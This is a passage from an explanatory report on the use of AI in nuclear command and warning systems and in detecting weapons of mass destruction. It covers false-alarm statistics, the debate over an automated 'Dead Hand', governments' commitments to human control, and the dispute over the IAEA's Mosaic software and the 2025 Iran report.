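Supporters of AI in NC3 mostly argue that it would give leaders better information and more time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI could improve decisions but must never make them on its own. Software could compare hundreds of data sources while officers are still calling each other. It doesn't tire, and it might detect that an apparent attack matches a training exercise. Some Chinese academics agree. One predicted in 2022 that AI would make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement, and the Tsinghua report suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders credible information about rivals they don't trust.

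The time software could save depends on where the delay is. If it cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president would gain three minutes, a large share of the ten available. But software can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. An assessment completed before the radar can detect the missile is faster because it omits the radar's independent check.

The case for using AI to prevent human slips is also mixed. A good check might have caught the simulated data in 1979, but ordinary error-checking code would have been enough to catch the 1980 fault. Adding AI would introduce new errors and the risk of automation bias.

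The record of false alarms is too short to show that people are a reliable safeguard, although critics of automation often cite Petrov as proof. The four alarms described here, counting both in June 1980, led to no mistaken launch. With only four cases, people's true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, using the same statistics as for a detector that passes every test. The record may also be biased, because a mistaken launch might have left nobody to study it. The alarms are better evidence for relying on independent sensors than for relying on people to stay calm.

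Maintenance looks like the safest use of predictive AI in nuclear warning. Correctly predicting a radar fault prevents a gap in warning, and wrongly predicting one leads to an unnecessary inspection. Crews still need to inspect equipment when the model predicts no fault.

### Automating the response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known case for wider automation in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. An enemy might then hope to destroy the American leadership before it could act. One remedy they considered was an automated AI system that would detect an attack and carry out responses the president had chosen in advance.

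The title refers to a Soviet system called Perimeter, which leaders were supposed to switch on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would, by most accounts, pass to a small crew in a bunker, so even Perimeter left the final step to people.

Lowther and McGiffin's strongest argument is that deterrence improves when an enemy knows that retaliation is certain. Choosing the response beforehand would also keep a human decision in the process. But the president would be deciding without knowing the circumstances, and a false alarm could trigger the response. If a system launched whenever two independent sensors agreed, one false agreement a century would mean about a 26% chance of an accidental nuclear war within 30 years. With the shared model from the earlier example, an accidental war in that period would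 be almost certain.

A system that waited for nuclear explosions before launching would be much less likely to launch by mistake. It would also be less necessary, because submarines at sea could still retaliate after the explosions if someone could get an order to them. Better communications and a clear line of succession would address that problem without letting software start a war. Stealthy missiles are also harder to detect, and a faster computer doesn't help if the sensors haven't detected them.

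In 2019 Jack Shanahan, who was then running the Pentagon's AI centre and had previously led Project Maven, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before adding AI.

### The case for limits

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a person should decide whether to launch, so the practical disagreement is about the steps before that decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a growing body of research describes risks that promises of a human in the loop don't fully address. A president who sees only the information one model has assembled still formally controls the decision, but may have no way to discover that the alarm is false.

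Comparing the harm from the two possible errors supports caution. If launching on a false alarm is 100 times as bad as waiting out a real attack and retaliating afterwards, the probability of a real attack must exceed 99% to justify launching on warning. In the example, even when two independent sensors reported an attack during a crisis, the probability was only 98%. Someone who thinks waiting would mean losing the ability to retaliate would choose a lower ratio. Secure submarines make caution easier because they preserve that ability.

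These calculations suggest more specific limits than keeping a human in the loop. States could require that at least two warning sources never share a model, training data or a network. They could show officers the raw readings beside the combined picture, and keep test data off live systems. They could also refuse to shorten assessment time just because software has become faster.

One objection to these limits is that rivals can't verify them. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no country will let them read the code in its warning system. Another is that AI changes too quickly for agreements to keep up. Perry World House replies that the pace of military adoption matters more, and that it is slow enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years. It adds that testing standards for commercial AI are partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret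 programmes. Most of the limits above would also reduce a country's own risk of a false alarm, so it would have reason to adopt them even if its rivals cheated.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association lists statements on human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. The statements differ in how much of the process they cover.

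| State | Commitment | What it seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning and launch |
| France and Britain, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Warning and launch |
| China, 2024, jointly with the United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The decision |
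| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions stay under human control | The decision |
| Pakistan, undated | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The decision |

American law is narrower than the American statement. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. An automatic launch would violate that principle. But the principle applies only to carrying out a decision, so it wouldn't prevent a model from shaping the warning that led to the decision.

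The Chinese commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. Saalman notes that China's definition of human control remains unclear, and that China's November 2025 policy paper on arms control went back to the broader phrase "relevant weapons systems", without specifically mentioning nuclear weapons. That may be only a change of wording, but the joint statement remains the clearest Chinese commitment.

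Perry World House says governments could relatively easily disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Government statements on the subject are political declarations, which a later government can drop. When the Arms Control Association last reviewed the subject in July 2026, it found that there were no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle behind these statements into practice.

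### The UN vote and the Shenzhen summit

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of these systems. It urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry them out.

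According to the United Nations, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), so China must have abstained. The United States, Britain and France had endorsed the resolution's principle in 2022. One likely reason they still voted against the resolution is that it covers whole command systems and asks for details that they keep secret.

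The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, but no second vote is known. India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

In November 2026 a more significant agreement seemed possible. The South China Morning Post reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials had spent weeks discussing limits on AI in nuclear command before a summit in Shenzhen. According to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, the talks covered rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use, though Russia was wary of formal restrictions.

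Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met on 19 November and issued a declaration with four main points: UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear risk, and the immunity of state officials from international courts (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but a limit on AI was not among the main points.

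AI could still come up in that dialogue, but Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that it has no date, venue or agenda yet. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. There is no sign that they agreed on what the guardrails would be or whether they would apply to nuclear weapons. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

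## Detecting and attributing weapons of mass destruction

Leaders have minutes to judge a missile warning but may have months or years to work out whether another state is building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or who has used them. The extra time lets them collect better evidence, but it also gives the other side time to hide evidence. Predictive models help mostly at the start, by picking out the images, shipments or disease reports that a person should examine.

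### Finding sites in satellite images

Some of the clearest public figures on how much AI can speed up a search come from a study of surface-to-air missile sites in China. These missiles aren't weapons of mass destruction, but the search problem is similar because there are a few small sites in a huge area. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) summarises the earlier study, in which a neural network scanned about 90,000 km² of the south-eastern coast and narrowed it to about 2,100 candidate locations, covering 135 km². People reviewed the candidates in about 42 minutes. Searching the whole area by eye would have taken about 57 hours, 81 times as long.

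That search found two new sites, bringing the known total to 16. Fewer than 1% of the candidates were real sites, but reviewers needed only about a second to check each candidate, presumably because missile sites have a distinctive layout.

For the 2020 paper, the researchers trained the main detector on 101 sites elsewhere in China, so the test region was new to it. They added detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles, and combined the results, which reduced errors by more than 85%. The combined system still found all 16 sites, but with so few sites, the true miss rate could be as high as 17%.

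A more general search system, *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), took two hours to search 119,000 km² around Pennsylvania for fracking wells and detected 3,200. It took 12 hours to search high-resolution images of Crimea for aircraft. The paper reports recall of over 90% for its models, but recall doesn't measure how many of the 3,200 detections were real wells.

Nuclear facilities are harder to find because they have no standard layout, and a uranium enrichment plant can look like any other large industrial building. Satellites with thermal sensors can detect heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that combining thermal images with AI shows early promise, but that fully automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise the signs.

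### Explosions, outbreaks and purchases

The CTBTO, which monitors the treaty banning nuclear tests, uses machine learning to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. Earthquakes therefore tend to produce stronger shear waves (which shake the ground from side to side) relative to their compression waves than explosions do.

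Linville, Pankow and Draper (2019), in *Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination*, trained models on five years of seismic records from Utah. The models gave the same label as human analysts more than 98% of the time. The researchers found that the analysts had been wrong in about 70% of the disagreements.

Such accuracy may not carry over to another region. A model in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) did very well on data from the Pacific Northwest but made frequent errors on outside data. It often mistook surface events, such as landslides, for explosions, and explosions recorded at close range for surface events. After the researchers added 1,866 recordings of surface events and 2,502 of explosions to the training data, the model was better at recognising surface events but still struggled with the explosions.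 *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022) had more success in new regions by giving a model physical measurements, including the ratio between the two types of wave, as well as the raw recordings.

A seismic model can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. The CTBTO therefore also monitors sound waves in the air and ocean and tests the air for radioactive material. In 2009 its stations recorded the shock from a North Korean nuclear test but detected no radioactive gas from it, so failing to detect gas doesn't rule out a nuclear test.

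Outbreak monitors estimate how many cases of an illness are normal for a place and season, then flag an unusual rise. Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches, overestimated flu levels in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues. Officials may also detect an outbreak without realising that somebody caused it. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately contaminated restaurant food, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials investigated at the time, but the authorities established that the contamination was deliberate only about a year later, after the group's leader accused some of his own followers.

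Models can also search customs and company records for suspicious purchases, such as an order for specialised industrial equipment that a new firm with no factory places through a third country. Their training examples come mostly from people who got caught, so the models may be worst at recognising more careful smugglers.

### Why the data are misleading

Few states have built nuclear weapons, and many of their programmes began decades ago. A model trained on those cases would learn what past programmes looked like, but a new programme might use different technology or suppliers. It might also return to old technology. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium by a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that Western intelligence hadn't expected.

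Civilian and military programmes also use much of the same equipment. Enrichment plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Similarly, vaccine factories could be used to make biological weapons, and pesticide plants could be used to make chemical weapons. A model can correctly identify a building or machine, but that doesn't show what the owner intends to use it for.

Governments may also give false explanations for what others observe. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published evidence that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A model trained on the official Soviet records would have learned to classify the outbreak as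 natural.

It is hard to confirm that a state has no secret programme. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding work at a site, and inspectors would find such work 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 15%. More visits that found nothing would reduce it further, unless the state had moved the work elsewhere.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, can check declared facilities much more thoroughly than it can search for undeclared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared facilities. If a state has only a standard inspection agreement, the IAEA doesn't report that the state has no undeclared facilities. An additional protocol gives the IAEA more power to investigate.

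### Concealment and planted evidence

States can avoid signs they know others are watching for. In 1995 American officials showed India satellite photographs of its preparations for a nuclear test, which helped India learn what to hide. Before its 1998 tests, India did much of the work at night and timed it around satellite passes, and American intelligence missed the preparations. A government that publishes a detector's results to justify an accusation could also show other states what to hide.

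Planting false signs is the opposite strategy. Forged documents appeared to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and the IAEA judged them inauthentic in March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. A rival could plant such documents to provoke an attack, while a weak state might fake a programme to deter one. Software can give a forgery too much weight if it counts three reports of the same document as three separate sources, so each item should be traceable to its origin. Analysts can also treat a document only as a reason to look for physical evidence, such as uranium particles, which is harder to fake.

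### Iraq before 2003

American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and didn't want to do so again. In 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that almost all the intelligence agencies' prewar judgements about these weapons had been wrong.

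Analysts' assumptions about Iraq's weapons affected which evidence they collected and how they read it. They treated one type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons. Satellite images showed more activity at suspected sites in 2002, at least partly because the satellites were photographing those sites more often. CIA analysts thought that high-strength aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but Department of Energy specialists correctly thought they were for rockets. When inspectors found no weapons, many officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding them.

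No AI was involved in these mistakes, but a model trained on the analysts' labels could have learned to associate the trucks with chemical weapons. Its alarms would then have looked like independent evidence for the analysts' conclusion.

### What Mosaic does

Mosaic was the IAEA's project to modernise its inspection software, though people often describe it as a Palantir program. The IAEA (2018) says the project ran from 2015 to 2018, cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house professionals and produced more than 20 applications. These help staff plan inspections, process states' declarations, store records and write reports. They also increased the open-source information the agency collects from tens of thousands of items a year to 140 million. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, by IAEA employees Abazi and Coyne (2018), describes custom-built applications that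 replaced a 20-year-old mainframe.

Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), citing IAEA documents, places a modified version of Palantir's predictive-policing software at Mosaic's "analytical core". The software maps the links between people, places and material. It also helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections, 60 of which had taken place in Iran since 2016, and could process some 400 million "digital objects" worldwide.

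Outside experts were already worried about false data. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that even a little of it could trigger a flurry of unnecessary inspections and derail the nuclear agreement with Iran. Andreas Persbo, who ran the verification group Vertic, warned that if analysts put an unqualified false assumption into the software, the result would be "convincing yourself that shadows are real".

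The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, says AI already helps to prioritise open-source information and review surveillance footage, but can't replace inspectors or "recommend safeguards conclusions". It also warns about biased training data and recommends testing satellite-image models under the agency's own working conditions.

### The claim about the 2025 Iran report

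On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Less than two weeks later, the former British diplomat Alastair Crooke wrote in *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (Ron Paul Institute, 2025) that the allegation had come from a Palantir algorithm. The article quotes the commentary outlet DD Geopolitics, which said that data from Palantir's Mosaic software "shaped" the IAEA's report of 31 May and that the software infers hostile intent from indirect signs.

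Klarenberg's *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* (2025) called it "highly probable" that bad data had triggered inspections. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) said Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report. By March 2026, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) was stating as fact that Palantir had informed the assessments that led to the strikes.

Crooke's article doesn't reproduce any Mosaic output or identify a passage in the report that came from it. It mentions Iran's claim that leaked documents showed IAEA director Rafael Grossi sharing Mosaic outputs with Israel, but that wouldn't show that an algorithm had shaped the report. The article also dates the board's vote to both 6 and 12 June, and misreports the 60 unscheduled inspections in Bloomberg's reporting as 60 suspicious sites.

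The public evidence suggests that the finding has an older, physical basis. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, explain that the board requested the report in November 2024, but a major IAEA investigation had been under way since 2019. Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, said inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations, which they visited in 2019 and 2020. He also accused Iran of trying to "sanitise the locations", according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025). Even if a false lead had sent the inspectors there, it wouldn't explain the uranium. Iran has suggested sabotage, which is a separate claim from one about an algorithm.

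Grossi denies that AI influenced the result. He said "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines", according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025). France 24 (2025) reported that he accepts AI helps to process some data but says the agency doesn't use it to judge compliance. In UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025), he also denies that the report led to war and says it contained nothing fundamentally new. Grossi has an interest in defending his agency, but his account fits the dates of the investigation.

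There is no public evidence that an algorithm produced the finding against Iran, though the software may have influenced the finding indirectly. The IAEA's infographic *MOSAIC* describes a single environment for all safeguards information, so the data behind the report almost certainly passed through the system. Palantir's tool could have affected which links analysts noticed or which documents they read first. Outsiders would need the agency's search logs and drafts to find out, and the agency doesn't appear to have released them.

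This secrecy feeds suspicion of the IAEA even if the claim is false. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts that Iran accused Grossi of bias after the strikes. The agency could address some of the suspicion by publishing what its models do and how inspectors check them, without revealing confidential data about any country.

### How much confirmation each response needs

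The board also did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Within days of the first strikes, Grossi said Iran had enough material for several warheads, but that there was no "tangible proof" of a programme or plan to make a weapon, according to Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*. Evidence may be strong enough to justify demanding answers from a government but too weak to justify bombing it.

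| Response | Harm if the suspicion is wrong | Can it be undone? | Reasonable confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Wasted effort and some loss of cooperation | Mostly | One credible lead that a person has checked |
| Sanction | Lost trade and hardship for civilians | Partly, over time | Two independent sources and a chance for the accused to reply |
| Strike | Deaths, possible war and lost access for inspectors | No | Recent physical evidence, independent sources and a strong reason not to wait |

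The rule used earlier to set alarm thresholds supports this order. If missing a real programme is 20 times as bad as a wasted inspection, a 5% probability is enough to justify sending inspectors. A strike would require a probability above 95% if a mistaken strike is 20 times as bad as failing to strike a real programme. Even then, the attacker would need a legal basis for using force.

Even a threat as terrible as a nuclear attack does not always justify a strike when its probability is small, because a government can often inspect first and strike later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a suspected programme is real, and a real one would have a 2% chance of producing a usable bomb during a three-month inspection. Waiting then carries a 0.6% risk of a bomb, while striking immediately carries a 70% risk of attacking a state with no such programme. According to the journalist Ron Suskind,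 US Vice President Dick Cheney took a different view in 2001, arguing that a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty.

Waiting is a weaker option when an attack is close or inspectors can't get in. It can also take years to agree on who used a weapon. The United States, Britain and France struck Syria a week after a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did not name the Syrian air force as responsible until January 2023. The three governments had blamed the right side, but states that strike this early ask others to trust intelligence that those others can't examine.

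A strike can also make later judgements about a weapons programme harder. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025) describes the June 2025 strikes as a major blow to both international verification and Iran's programme. Eight months later, the IAEA still couldn't verify the condition or location of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, according to UNN's *IAEA recorded suspicious activity by Iran at nuclear facilities previously bombed*.

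The same problem affects Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that IAEA inspectors have never visited. Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog spots construction activity at Iran’s suspected nuclear site* reports that in September 2026 Grossi said there were signs of movement there but no "concrete information" about its purpose. Hindustan Times' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's nuclear site* reports that analysts at CSIS couldn't determine whether Iran had moved centrifuges inside, and thought the site couldn't yet enrich uranium. President Trump threatened to strike the site despite this uncertainty.

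By the standard in the table, those images justify an urgent request for an inspection but not a strike. Iran's refusal to let inspectors in adds to the suspicion, but Iran may have reasons other than hiding a weapon. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Even a vision model that could count every truck on the road to the mountain couldn't establish what the trucks were delivering.
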